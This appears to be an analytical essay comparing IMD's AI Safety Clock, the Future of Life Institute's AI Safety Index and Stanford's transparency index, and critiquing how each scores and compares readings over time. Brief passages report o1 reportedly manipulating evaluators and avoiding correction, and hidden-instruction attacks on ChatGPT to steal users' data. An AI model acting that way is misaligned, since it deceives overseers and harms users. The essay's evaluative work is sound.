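Midnight on the clock represents the arrival of uncontrolled artificial general intelligence (UAGI). IMD's *AI Safety Clock*, the web page that shows the clock's current time, defines UAGI in two ways. The looser definition covers autonomous AI systems that work without human oversight and could cause significant harm. The stricter one requires a system that excels at cognitive tasks, carries out complex operations unsupervised in a wide range of environments and can act on the physical world. A drone that picks its own targets arguably meets the looser definition already but falls far short of the stricter one.

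IMD has also described the harm in different ways. In the launch announcement, IMD (2024) defined midnight as the point when UAGI could inflict "significant harm on humanity". A month later, Wade wrote in Time of a tipping point where UAGI could bring about "existential risks", which are much more severe. A long blackout across a continent would cause significant harm but wouldn't threaten humanity's existence. A year after the launch, IMD (2025) defined midnight as the moment when UAGI could become uncontrollable or dangerously misaligned with human interests. All three versions describe what could happen, so midnight might pass without any visible event, and people could disagree for years about whether it had.

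### From three dimensions to a time

IMD assesses AI on three dimensions: sophistication (how well it reasons and solves problems), autonomy (how far it works without human input) and execution (its ability to affect the physical world, including infrastructure and weapons). A dashboard tracks more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, and the team also uses expert reports and its own desk research. A team of experts at Wade's centre set the clock's initial time. IMD says it combines data with independent experts' assessments because research shows that combined judgments tend to be more accurate. It does not publish a list of these experts or their individual assessments.

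IMD also publishes no scores for the three dimensions, no weights and no rule for turning them into minutes. Readers know only that the dial runs from 11 pm to midnight, which IMD (2024) mentioned in its first update to explain why a three-minute move was "a major bump". Wade wrote in Time that the world was "about halfway there" at 29 minutes to midnight, which treats the dial as a measure of distance covered. On that reading, the world was 67 percent of the way at 20 minutes and is 70 percent of the way at 18. IMD has not said what state of AI 11 pm would represent, so it is unclear what these are percentages of.

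The missing rule matters because a simple average doesn't fit IMD's own account of the risk. IMD argues that even a highly sophisticated and autonomous AI poses limited risk if it cannot carry out its plans, which supports using a geometric mean. Suppose sophistication is 80 out of 100, autonomy is 60 and execution is 20, and the clock's hand moves 0.6 minutes for each point of the combined score.

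| What changes | Movement under the arithmetic mean | Movement under the geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Sophistication rises from 80 to 90 | 2.0 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| Execution rises from 20 to 30 | 2.0 minutes | 4.0 minutes |

The clock's actual moves have ranged from two to four minutes, so the choice of rule could account for the whole difference between a small move and the largest one.

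In IMD's *AI on the brink* (2024), Wade wrote that the clock moves away from midnight whenever governments put meaningful guardrails in place. According to Wade, the European Union's AI Act had helped push it back, and the California governor's veto of an AI safety bill had moved it closer. But the published time was 29 minutes to midnight both at launch and in that article, so readers cannot see either adjustment. No published reading has ever moved back. When the clock moved forward in March 2026, IMD noted that the EU had begun to enforce its law, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue, and that the United States was deregulating. Readers cannot tell from the published time how much Europe's enforcement offset that move, if at all.

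### The readings

IMD (2026) announced the clock's latest move on 16 March 2026. IMD's page still showed 18 minutes to midnight on 5 September 2026, and a search found no later reading.

| Date | Minutes to midnight | Change | Pace since last reading (minutes per month) | Main reasons IMD gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | – | – | Rapid advances in language models, early AI agents, little physical impact so far |
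| 18 December 2024 | 26 | 3 closer | 1.0 | Agents, open-source models, competition in chips, defence ties, expected US deregulation |
| 25 February 2025 | 24 | 2 closer | 0.9 | Cheap open models such as DeepSeek, more agents, US and Chinese investment, deregulation, companies putting commerce before safety |
| 19 September 2025 | 20 | 4 closer | 0.6 | GPT-5 and other new models, agents across whole companies, weaponisation, humanoid robots, AI in critical infrastructure |
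| 16 March 2026 | 18 | 2 closer | 0.3 | Mainstream use of agents, a run of new models, robots, military use, US and EU rules moving apart |

IMD appears to have moved the clock's hand more than once for some developments. In September 2025 it wrote that AI agents had "crossed from experimentation to mainstream deployment". In March 2026 it used almost the same words for "the most defining shift" since October 2025. The March update also lists President Trump's January 2025 repeal of earlier executive orders on AI safety. IMD had already cited the administration's deregulation as a prospect in December 2024 and as a fact in February 2025. The December 2024 update includes a retired general's appointment to OpenAI's board in June of that year, three months before IMD first set the clock.

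The clock's time represents a level of risk, so an old event can still help justify the current reading. It justifies a new move only if its effects have grown or the team had underrated it. IMD may well think that agents spread much further between September and March, but it gives no measure of how widely companies used them on either date. If the team starts from the previous reading and lists worrying developments since then, counting some of them twice, the hand will creep forward even when the danger stays the same. Back-scoring would catch this, but it needs a score for each dimension at each date, and IMD's table of the first four readings has only short descriptions such as "GPT-5, Genie 3, HRM advanced reasoning".

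### Reasons that have little to do with losing control

Some of the evidence IMD cites fits the definition of midnight well. In December 2024 it cited experiments in which OpenAI's o1 model reportedly tried to manipulate its evaluators and avoid correction. In March 2026 it cited a study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, in which AI models in simulated nuclear crises used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games.

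Much of the rest concerns people using AI as they intend to. The March 2026 update reports that the payments company Block cut 40 percent of its staff and cited AI efficiencies, and that women's jobs are more exposed to automation than men's. These are serious matters, but they do not show that people have lost control of AI, and neither does Microsoft putting agents in the Windows taskbar. The September 2025 update lists, among the developments in autonomy, a Salesforce product that IMD calls the "gold standard for trust and control". Better control over agents should reduce the risk of uncontrolled AI, but IMD does not explain which way this product moved the clock's hand.

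Weaponisation is a harder case. IMD has included weapons under execution from the start, and an AI system that already operates weapons would be more dangerous if people lost control of it. But many of the items are about armed forces buying AI, such as Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. These items are evidence that the military is acquiring more AI, but not that anyone has less control over it. Competition between states is even less directly related to loss of control. In early 2025 IMD argued that the race between the United States and China reduces the incentive to be careful. That is plausible, but it makes rivalry a cause of the danger, so a clock that counts both the rivalry and the reckless deployment it leads to counts the same problem twice.

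The clock had most of this breadth from the start. IMD's launch announcement listed chips and weaponisation among the things that push the hand forward, and Electronics Media's *AI Safety Clock shows current level of risk to humanity*, which reported the launch, added job replacement. Wade's early articles gave Russian election interference and deepfakes as examples of harm, though people were behind both. The published description of the method was nearly the same in September 2026 as in May 2025. Scope drift is therefore a smaller problem here than for the Doomsday Clock. The mismatch between what IMD says it measures and what it counts has existed since 2024. Readers could compare the readings with some confidence as a rough gauge of how fast AI is spreading and how little governments restrain it, but the readings are much weaker evidence about the risk of losing control of AI.

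### When the clock would reach midnight

The clock moved 11 minutes in the 18 months from September 2024 to March 2026, or about 0.61 minutes a month. At that pace the remaining 18 minutes would last

$$\frac{18}{11/18} \approx 29.5 \text{ months}$$

and midnight would fall in August 2028. The date depends heavily on which stretch of the record one continues.

| Period | Minutes per month | Midnight at that pace |
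|---|---|---|
| First year, to September 2025 | 0.75 | December 2027 |
| Launch to March 2026 | 0.61 | August 2028 |
| September 2025 to March 2026 | 0.33 | September 2030 |
| Launch to September 2026, with no move after March | 0.46 | December 2029 |

IMD doesn't endorse any such forecast. It describes the clock as a signal of trends, and compares predicting UAGI to betting on a lottery that may not have a ticket. Even so, unless the hand moves back, the clock must reach midnight within a few years, slow down or have midnight redefined.

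The clock has already slowed, moving fewer minutes per month with each update. IMD called the four-minute move of September 2025 its "biggest leap yet", but that move covered nearly seven months and was slower per month than either of the two before it. In the same update, IMD wrote of "the accelerating pace of risk escalation". The clock could slow while the risk accelerates if the team, like the Bulletin's board, is making smaller moves to avoid reaching midnight. The team may also have come to think that the risk is growing more slowly, though nothing in its updates suggests so.

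The existing definitions of midnight differ so much that IMD could easily adopt a new one without much notice. If the clock reaches two or three minutes to midnight and no AI has escaped control, IMD could say that midnight means an existential threat instead of significant harm, as Wade already wrote in Time.

IMD may have already changed its rule for moving the clock. In March 2026 it wrote that the next move would probably depend less on another powerful model than on whether AI crosses certain thresholds. It mentioned agents that run continuously across organisations with minimal human oversight, and models that plan strategically over longer periods or coordinate with other AI systems. It also pointed to AI's growing role in military decisions and critical infrastructure. IMD had based earlier moves on an accumulation of news, including many new models. If it now waits for thresholds,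 a one-minute move after March 2026 will mean something different from one before it. The change might also explain why the clock stayed at 18 minutes through the summer.

### Eighteen minutes instead of twenty

IMD argues that most predictions about artificial general intelligence are speculative opinions, and that its clock is more rigorous and makes a complicated subject understandable to the public and business leaders. Wade wrote in Time that the warning is "based on hard data". The news feeds and model releases are data, but converting them to 18 minutes takes judgment, much like the opinions IMD wants to improve on. IMD lists one such opinion, Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 percent chance of human extinction within 30 years without strict regulation. Readers can compare that estimate with other forecasts, but they cannot do the same with 18 minutes or the Bulletin's 85 seconds.

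The argument for giving AI its own clock is stronger. The Bulletin's four-second move in 2026 may have had nothing to do with AI, but every move of IMD's clock concerns AI in some way. IMD can also change the time whenever it sees fit, which suits a technology that changes a good deal between one January and the next. IMD could publish a separate time for each dimension and keep both advantages.

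IMD's material gives a company's board no reason to act differently when the clock stands at 18 minutes rather than 20. In November 2024, when it stood at 29, Wade advised companies to build in internal controls and put risk experts on AI development teams from the outset, and governments to pass coordinated laws and set up an international monitoring body. All of that applies equally at 18. IMD says the clock is meant to inform discussion "rather than dictate policy", so advice that stays the same is not a failure by IMD's own standard, and a director might still use the announcement to get AI onto the agenda.

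The March 2026 update gives a board more to act on than the clock time does. It reports that researchers at the security company Tenable found seven weaknesses in ChatGPT that could let attackers use hidden instructions to steal users' data. It also reports a call at the Davos meeting to give AI agents only the access they need for each task. A board can ask this week whether its own agents have more access than they need. A regulator could find out how many firms in its sector run agents that act across company boundaries with nobody checking, a condition close to one of IMD's thresholds.

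The clock's time could guide decisions only if IMD said in advance what each part of the dial means. IMD already has part of such a scheme. According to InfoKomputer, an Indonesian technology magazine, Wade distinguishes four phases of risk (low, medium, high and critical) and said at the launch that the world was passing from medium to high. If each phase takes up a quarter of the dial, the high phase starts at 30 minutes, just before the launch setting of 29, and the critical phase starts at 15. IMD has published no such boundaries, so the match with Wade's statement may be a coincidence. If it isn't, the next three minutes matter much more than the last two did, because they would bring the clock to the critical phase, and a board would want to know what IMD thinks it should do differently at that point.

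## The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index grades AI companies from A+ to F on how responsibly they develop their systems. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technology, has published four editions since December 2024. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+. Unlike the two clocks, which describe how much danger the world is in, the index grades what companies do about that danger. The institute also publishes the indicators, the evidence, the reviewers' names and a score to two decimal places, so readers can see much of what changed between editions.

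### How a company gets its grade

Staff at the institute first collect evidence on each indicator from company policies, research papers, news reports, benchmark results and model cards, the documents that companies publish alongside new models. They also survey each company on matters that are rarely public, such as how employees can report safety concerns. They compile all of this into evidence sheets. The sheet for external testing, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), records which outside groups had tested a model before release, what access they had, which threats they looked for and how freely they could publish.

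The sheets go to a panel of outside experts, most of them academics. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has six domains. Risk Assessment covers how a company tests its models for dangers, and Current Harms mostly covers safety benchmarks and real incidents. The other four are Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety, Governance & Accountability, and Information Sharing. Reviewers grade only the domains they know well, and they give each company one letter grade per domain. The institute sets no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain.

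The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domains. If $g_{rd}$ is the grade that reviewer $r$ gives in domain $d$, and $n_d$ reviewers grade that domain, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{d=1}^{6}\left(\frac{1}{n_d}\sum_{r=1}^{n_d} g_{rd}\right)$$

The index converts letter grades to numbers on the American grade-point scale and uses the same numbers as minimum scores for the final grade. A D starts at 1.0, a C- at 1.7, a C at 2.0, a C+ at 2.3 and a B- at 2.7, so a company with 2.69 gets a C+.

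Each domain counts for a sixth of the score however many indicators it has. This avoids one problem with equal weights, because the institute can add indicators to a domain without making the domain count for more. But it gives individual indicators different amounts of influence. If reviewers weighted the indicators in a domain equally, each of the four in Existential Safety would make up about 4 percent of the total score, and each of the ten in Information Sharing less than 2 percent.

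### Four editions and six companies

The editions differ in size and in how many companies answered the survey.

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Reviewers | Companies that answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 42 | 7 | 2 |
| July 2025 | 7 | 33 | 6 | 3 |
| December 2025 | 8 | 35 | 8 | 5 |
| July 2026 | 9 | 37 | 7 | 5 |

The Future of Life Institute's publications give different numbers of indicators for the July 2025 index. The two-page summary, *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), gives 34, while the full report, *AI Safety Index* (2025), gives 33 and lists all 33 by name. The December edition of *AI Safety Index* (2025) repeats the figure of 34, but its new total of 35 is only consistent with 33, because the institute removed two indicators, replaced them with one and added three more.

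The number of survey responses for 2024 also depends on what counts as a response. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) answered the questions, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta only pointed to material they had already published. OpenAI declined to take part.

Six companies appear in every edition:

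| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | 1.11 (D) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| xAI | 0.75 (D-) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
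| Average of these six | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |
| Average of all companies in the edition | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.56 | 1.27 |

The six companies in the matched sample score well above their 2024 level. But the average of all companies is back where it started, because the three that joined later (DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and the French company Mistral) all have low scores.

Most of that rise came in July 2025, when the institute also replaced much of its list of indicators. For example, it dropped carbon offsets, data crawling and terms of service, and added the publication of system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives its model. Anthropic's transparency grade rose from D+ to A- in seven months. The two grades are at least two points apart, so this domain accounts for between 0.33 and 0.45 of the company's overall rise of 0.51. The old domain covered lobbying, testimony to policymakers,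 leaders' statements about catastrophic risk, openness about safety evaluations and the company's score on a separate transparency index. Only the item on leaders' statements has a close counterpart among the new domain's six indicators. Anthropic may have become more open in those months, but the two grades measure largely different things, and the institute did not rescore the 2024 evidence using the new indicators.

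### What "largely stable" covers

The comparison between December 2025 and July 2026 is more reliable. The Future of Life Institute writes that it can track each company's practices over time by "holding its indicators largely stable". It kept all 35 indicators and added two to Current Harms, one on major safety incidents and how companies responded, and one on military use of AI. Robert Trager, who studies international AI governance at Oxford, joined the panel, and Mistral joined the list of companies. The evidence sheets already explained Chinese regulation and the European Union's code of practice for AI. Staff added new state laws from California, New York and Illinois, and told reviewers to treat them as context, not as a grading rule.

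The claim of stability fairly describes the list, but the grades also depend on who assigns them, what evidence the graders have and how they interpret it.

Four people have graded every edition: Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Sneha Revanur. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Jessica Newman of Berkeley graded in December 2025 but not in July 2026, though the institute mentions only Trager's arrival and calls the rest of the panel "largely unchanged". A harsh reviewer who stays on the panel distorts comparisons over time very little, because the harshness affects both editions, but a reviewer's departure can shift scores between editions. Suppose all eight December reviewers had graded every domain, and the two who left had been one step (0.3 points) more generous than the other six. Their departure would lower every company's score by 0.075 points, even if Trager graded like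 those who stayed.

Nobody outside the institute can check whether anything like this happened, because individual grades are confidential. Without revealing those grades, the institute could publish a second set of scores based only on the six reviewers who graded both editions.

The evidence behind a company's score changes when the company starts or stops answering the survey. Meta answered for the first time in July 2026 and its score rose by 0.22, while xAI stopped answering and its score fell by 0.52. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each scored higher in the edition in which they began to answer. The rises could be a coincidence, since scores were rising in those editions anyway, and a company that cooperates with a safety survey may well be improving in other ways. But xAI's grades fell most in Governance & Accountability, from D to F, and Information Sharing, from C to D.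 The survey has 16 questions on whistleblowing, which counts towards governance, and answering the survey is itself an indicator of information sharing. Part of xAI's fall probably reflects missing evidence, though refusing to answer is arguably also bad conduct.

The benchmarks in the Current Harms domain have changed too. For the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute removed two tests of how well models resist attack, because nobody could repeat them on newer models. It replaced them with a set of tests run by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. That set is itself a composite that covers deception, overconfidence, jailbreaks and help with biological weapons. The replacement is a reasonable improvement, since researchers can rerun the new tests on each year's models, but a company's grades for this domain before and after the switch rest on different tests.

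Risk Assessment is the best check on whether grades stay stable when the indicators do not change, because its six indicators had the same names and definitions in December 2025 and July 2026. Six of the eight companies in both editions got a lower letter, and only Meta got a higher one. Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from B to C+, although the institute writes that the leading companies had "maintained" their evaluation processes. Z.ai fell from D+ to F. The companies had released new models since the previous edition, and some may have documented the testing of those models less well. The reviewers may also have become stricter, and the published grades are consistent with either explanation.

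DeepSeek's record is harder to explain by conduct alone. It scored 0.37, then 1.02, then 0.47, and never answered the survey. Its score rose in the edition when the institute began explaining Chinese regulation to reviewers and Yi Zeng of Beijing joined the panel. These changes were meant to correct a bias the institute had admitted in July 2025, so the higher score may have been the more accurate one. But both changes were still in place when the score fell by more than half. The scores would reflect DeepSeek's practices only if the company had improved a good deal within five months and then lost nearly all of that improvement.

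Four of the eight companies rose in Current Harms, two fell and two stayed the same, even though the two new indicators, on wrongful deaths and military contracts, should have lowered grades. The institute reports that reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, whose grade rose from C+ to B-. Military applications had been an indicator under governance in 2024, before the institute dropped it. The institute has also moved lobbying from transparency to governance and back to information sharing. Such moves can change a company's score even when its lobbying stays the same, because one poor answer matters more among four indicators than among ten.

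One addition from December 2025 looks like scope drift. Information Sharing now includes whether a company endorsed the institute's own statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A company can be completely open about its models and still disagree with that statement.

### OpenAI's lost plus

OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ in December 2025 to a C in July 2026 because its score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28, crossing the boundary at 2.30. Google DeepMind's score dropped more than twice as much, by 0.07, but it kept its C because it started further from a boundary. In the July scorecard, OpenAI's grade has a downward arrow and Google DeepMind's does not. The institute itself seems to have made an error at this boundary, since the text above one of its scorecards gives OpenAI's 2.28 as a C+.

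Small changes in grading can move a score by 0.03. If five reviewers grade a domain and one of them gives a B- instead of a B, the domain score falls by 0.06 and the overall score by 0.01. OpenAI's whole decline is equivalent to three of 30 grades each dropping by one step. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute lowered the grade in one domain by one step for companies that ignored the survey, which reduced their overall scores by about 0.05.

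The small overall decline also hides larger changes that nearly cancel out. OpenAI's grades fell in Risk Assessment, Governance & Accountability and Information Sharing, and rose in Current Harms and Existential Safety. Only its Safety Frameworks grade stayed the same, at C+. Readers who want to know what changed at OpenAI need the domain grades, because the overall grade gives the impression that the company got slightly worse at everything.

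### Counting Existential Safety twice

The institute chose to weight the six domains equally, so a company's plans for keeping control of its AI count for as much as its information sharing. The institute's own text suggests giving those plans more weight, since it describes planning for existential risk as a pressing need and criticizes leading governance frameworks for not explicitly addressing it.

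Anthropic's letters in July 2026 were C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+. Converted to numbers, they average

$$\frac{2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3}{6} = 2.55$$

This is below the published 2.66 because each letter rounds the domain score down. Counting the 1.3 for Existential Safety twice gives

$$\frac{15.3 + 1.3}{7} \approx 2.37$$

The published overall score can be used to estimate more accurately what the institute would have reported with these weights. Six times 2.66 gives the sum of Anthropic's unrounded domain scores, and a D+ means the extra domain score is between 1.3 and 1.7, so the reweighted score must be between about 2.47 and 2.52. The table shows the same calculation for the next three companies.

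| Company | Average of letters | Existential Safety twice, from letters | Published score | Existential Safety twice, from published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.37 | 2.66 (C+) | 2.47–2.52 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 1.99 | 2.28 (C) | 2.14–2.20 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 1.81 | 2.01 (C) | 1.87–1.91 (C-) |
| Meta | 1.05 | 0.90 | 1.32 (D+) | 1.13–1.23 (D) |

These four companies stay in the same order, so this weight matters little to a customer choosing between Anthropic and Meta. Their grades are less stable than their ranking. Google DeepMind and Meta each drop a grade step without doing anything differently, and Anthropic's score falls by about 0.14 to 0.19, at least ten times as much as it changed between the last two editions.

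The weights also affect how the overall scores change over time. In Existential Safety, Anthropic's four grades are D+, D, D and D+, and Google DeepMind's are D, D-, D and D. Both companies' overall scores have risen by about half a point since 2024, so nearly all of that rise came from other domains. It would be a mistake to read a rise from 2.13 to 2.66 as progress towards keeping very powerful AI under control, although the institute publishes everything needed to see this.

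### An absolute scale for a moving danger

From the first edition, the institute has told reviewers to grade companies on an absolute scale, not against each other. In 2024 it gave them a rough rubric for each domain. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the web page for the July 2025 edition, describes "fixed performance standards". This rules out giving a mediocre company an A because the others are worse, but it leaves open what the standard is fixed to.

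Suppose a company runs the same tests for dangerous abilities on two successive models. The first model can barely write working attack code, and the second finds security holes that experts have missed for years. The company gets a B both times if a B stands for a certain set of tests, but its second grade should be lower if a B stands for testing that is adequate to the danger. Both standards are absolute. Readers can use the first to compare what companies do across years, but they have to judge for themselves whether it is enough. A falling score under the second may mean only that AI has become more dangerous.

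The institute's July 2026 report opens with Anthropic's Mythos system, which found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and could write code to exploit them, in some cases for less than $50 a run. With this in mind, reviewers may have wanted more from the same six indicators of Risk Assessment than they did in December. If so, the drop from B to C+ would be quite reasonable, but it would not be evidence that testing got worse. The legal material could have a similar effect. A reviewer who learns that a practice is becoming a legal duty may give a company less credit for it, despite instructions to treat the law as background.

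According to the July 2026 report, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported the retreat. One reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks, the companies' published rules for handling dangerous models, rose from C+ to B-, and Meta's rose from D+ to C-.

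These grades may still be right. The domain has four indicators, which cover how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risks. A longer document with more detailed threat models and a promise of outside audits can score higher on them even without the pledge to pause. The improvements offset the loss of the pledge, which is compensability within a single domain. Anyone who regards the pledge as the main point of a safety framework would give a much lower grade and find the rising series misleading.

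Letting reviewers recalibrate without notice produces what the questionnaire researchers called beta change, a shift in the rater's own scale. The institute could check for it with little extra work by adding one or two of the previous edition's evidence sheets, with the company's name removed, to each new batch. If the panel gave a C+ to evidence that the earlier panel had given a B, readers would know roughly how far the scale had moved. Reviewers might recognise the company, which would make the check imperfect but still useful.

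### Other scorecards inside the index

The institute relies on others for some of its evidence and judgments. In July 2025 it used an assessment of safety frameworks by SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how companies manage risk. Since December 2025 it has used SaferAI's indicators but left the scoring to its own panel. Anthropic's grade in this area rose from C in July 2025 to C+ in December. Both reports list the same four indicators, but the grades reflect the change in how the institute used SaferAI's work as well as any changes at Anthropic.

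For safety research, the index uses a tracker from AI Lab Watch, a site on which the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman assessed what leading AI companies were doing to avert catastrophic risks. According to the Future of Life Institute, the site was last updated on 15 September 2025, almost nine months before the evidence for the July 2026 edition closed. The institute's staff have added later research, along with work from companies that the tracker never covered. If they count a borderline paper that Stein-Perlman would have left out, a company can appear to have stepped up its research in late 2025. AI Lab Watch's own scores are stable because nobody is changing the method any more, but they describe companies as they were in September 2025.

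Borrowing from other organizations saves work and brings in people who know a subject better than a general panel does. It also means that a change in another organization's method can alter the AI Safety Index without any decision by the institute. If the institute and SaferAI rank companies in a similar order, the two rankings don't independently confirm each other, because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence.

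### The case for letting experts decide

Meta's governance grade is a good argument against replacing the institute's panel with a checklist and fixed weights. Reviewers found the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but they marked the company down because it was actively enforcing an agreement that stops a former insider from criticising it. A checklist that awards points for a written policy would have missed this unless someone had thought beforehand to ask about such agreements. Reviewers also described some companies' signatures on safety commitments as "generic", although those companies still got a little credit for signing.

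Reviewers' discretion therefore gives some protection against the Goodhart effect, because a company that publishes a document to earn a point cannot be sure that a reviewer will give it credit. Reviewers can also respond when the indicators cover the wrong things. In July 2026, for example, one reviewer criticised companies for defining dangerous capabilities too narrowly and never explaining how they chose which risks to test for.

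In its July 2025 report, the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that flexible weighting "may introduce inconsistencies", and in its 2026 report it acknowledged a tension between experts' discretion and consistent grading. The trade-off seems acceptable for comparing companies within one edition, since the same reviewers see the same kind of evidence on all of them. It is much less acceptable for comparing editions, because a reviewer may give an indicator more weight than last time and the score won't show the change.

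The institute could leave reviewers their discretion and also ask them for a quick mark on each indicator, with no rule linking the marks to the domain grade. Readers could then see whether a lower grade came with lower marks or whether reviewers had graded the same marks more harshly. With nine companies and 37 indicators, a reviewer who graded everything would have to give 333 extra marks, which is a lot to ask of volunteers. Marking only the six Risk Assessment indicators would require 54.

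### Whether the grades change what companies do

The index is meant to put pressure on companies as well as to measure them. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who served on the first panel, argued that such evaluations help hold firms to their commitments and can encourage competitors to behave more responsibly. Grades suit this purpose because they are easy to understand and attract more attention than a table of 35 indicators would. The institute's July 2025 press release, *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review* (Hardin, 2025), presented the results as a competition. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), a Fortune report on the December grades, compared them to a report card that no company would want on the fridge.

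Publicizing the index's grades works best when readers understand what they cover. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* warns business customers that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs, and recommends using the index to compare how vendors govern themselves. This advice is sensible because five of the six domains are mostly about policies, testing procedures and disclosure.

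The clearest sign that the index influences companies is their participation in its survey. Two companies answered it in 2024 and five in each of the last two editions, although the first increase coincided with a cut in the questionnaire from 85 questions to 34. The survey exists only because of the index, so companies presumably answer it with their grades in mind. Their answers have revealed information that was not public before, such as details of Google DeepMind's whistleblowing policy.

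Whistleblowing is also the area where companies' conduct most closely followed the institute's advice. In July 2025 the institute urged Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to publish their full whistleblowing policies, as OpenAI had done. By December Anthropic had shared details and promised a public version, and by July 2026 it had published one. But companies also faced pressure from outside the index. Less than two weeks after the July 2025 edition came out, the Future of Life Institute joined a coalition of more than 30 organisations and experts making the same demand. OpenAI had published its policy only after journalists revealed that it was using highly restrictive agreements to stop people from criticising the company.

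Meta and xAI published safety frameworks in 2025, which the index also rewards. The law and earlier promises are at least as likely to explain this as the index is. Both companies had pledged at a 2024 summit in Seoul to write such frameworks, and the institute itself connects the newer versions to approaching deadlines in American and European law. Z.ai made the same pledge. The institute reminded it of the pledge in July 2025, gave it an F, and a year later still found no published framework.

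The institute had presented its suggestions as ways to improve a score "with relatively modest effort". Companies are most likely to take the easy steps, but these are weak evidence that a company has become more careful. The institute also made a harder request, that every company publish a first concrete plan for controlling the superhuman AI it hopes to build. This has had little success. In July 2026 the reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the three best companies.

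Some practices that the institute praised have not lasted either. In July 2025 it commended Anthropic for running the only trials with human participants on whether AI helps people create biological threats, and for not training its models on users' data. By December, Anthropic had left such a trial out of its latest round of risk assessment and had begun to train on users' conversations by default. The institute recorded both changes as deteriorations, but Anthropic's overall score rose from 2.64 to 2.67.

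## The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies from 0 to 100 on how much they disclose about their main foundation model, the kind of large general-purpose model that chatbots run on. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) hosts the index, and a team from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT published the third edition in December 2025. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. The team concludes that transparency improved and then deteriorated, and Stanford HAI announced the latest edition under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

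But the 2025 edition also used a new list of indicators, covered a different set of companies, and had fewer companies that reported on themselves. A company's score is the number of indicators it satisfies, and the team publishes every company's score, so readers can calculate how much of the fall came from the change of companies. This is harder to do with expert letter grades like those of the AI Safety Index.

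### A hundred yes/no questions

The indicators fall into three domains. Upstream indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data, human labour and computing power. Model indicators cover its properties, capabilities and risks. Downstream indicators cover how the company distributes the model, what users may do with it and what effects it has. The original list had 32, 33 and 35 indicators in these domains, and the 2025 list has 34, 30 and 36. All indicators count equally, so a company gets the same credit for publishing its terms of use as for revealing what it spent on building the model.

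Two members of the team score each indicator independently and settle disagreements by discussion. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that they initially agreed on 85.2 percent of scores in 2023, 85.3 percent in 2024 and 89.4 percent in 2025. High agreement within a year doesn't show that the same evidence would have earned the same score a year earlier. However, all seven researchers behind the 2024 edition also worked on the 2025 one, so the index has had more continuity than one with a changing panel.

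The companies then see their scores and can reply. In 2025 the average company clarified, corrected or updated its disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and its score rose by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points. A company's score therefore depends a good deal on how much effort its staff put into replying, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge.

### The rise of 2024

The average score rose from 37 to 58 in the 2024 edition. That edition kept the same 100 indicators and the same standard for each, so changes to them cannot explain the rise. The change of companies explains little of it, because the eight developers in both editions gained 19 points on average, close to the overall rise of 21. Hugging Face, one of the eight, was scored on a different model developed with different partners each time. Excluding Hugging Face, which gained 32 points, the average gain is about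 17.

The team did change how it collected evidence. In 2023 the researchers searched the internet for information that ten companies had made public. In 2024 they asked companies to write a report addressing each indicator, which could include information the companies had not published before. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that this new information added 14.2 points to the average score. Without it, the average would have been about 44, only seven points above the 2023 average.

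Some of those seven points may come from documents that already existed in 2023 but that the researchers missed. When the team went back to searching for information on six companies in 2025, it also used an AI agent, which it had not done in 2023. The agent found additional relevant information on an average of 13 indicators per company.

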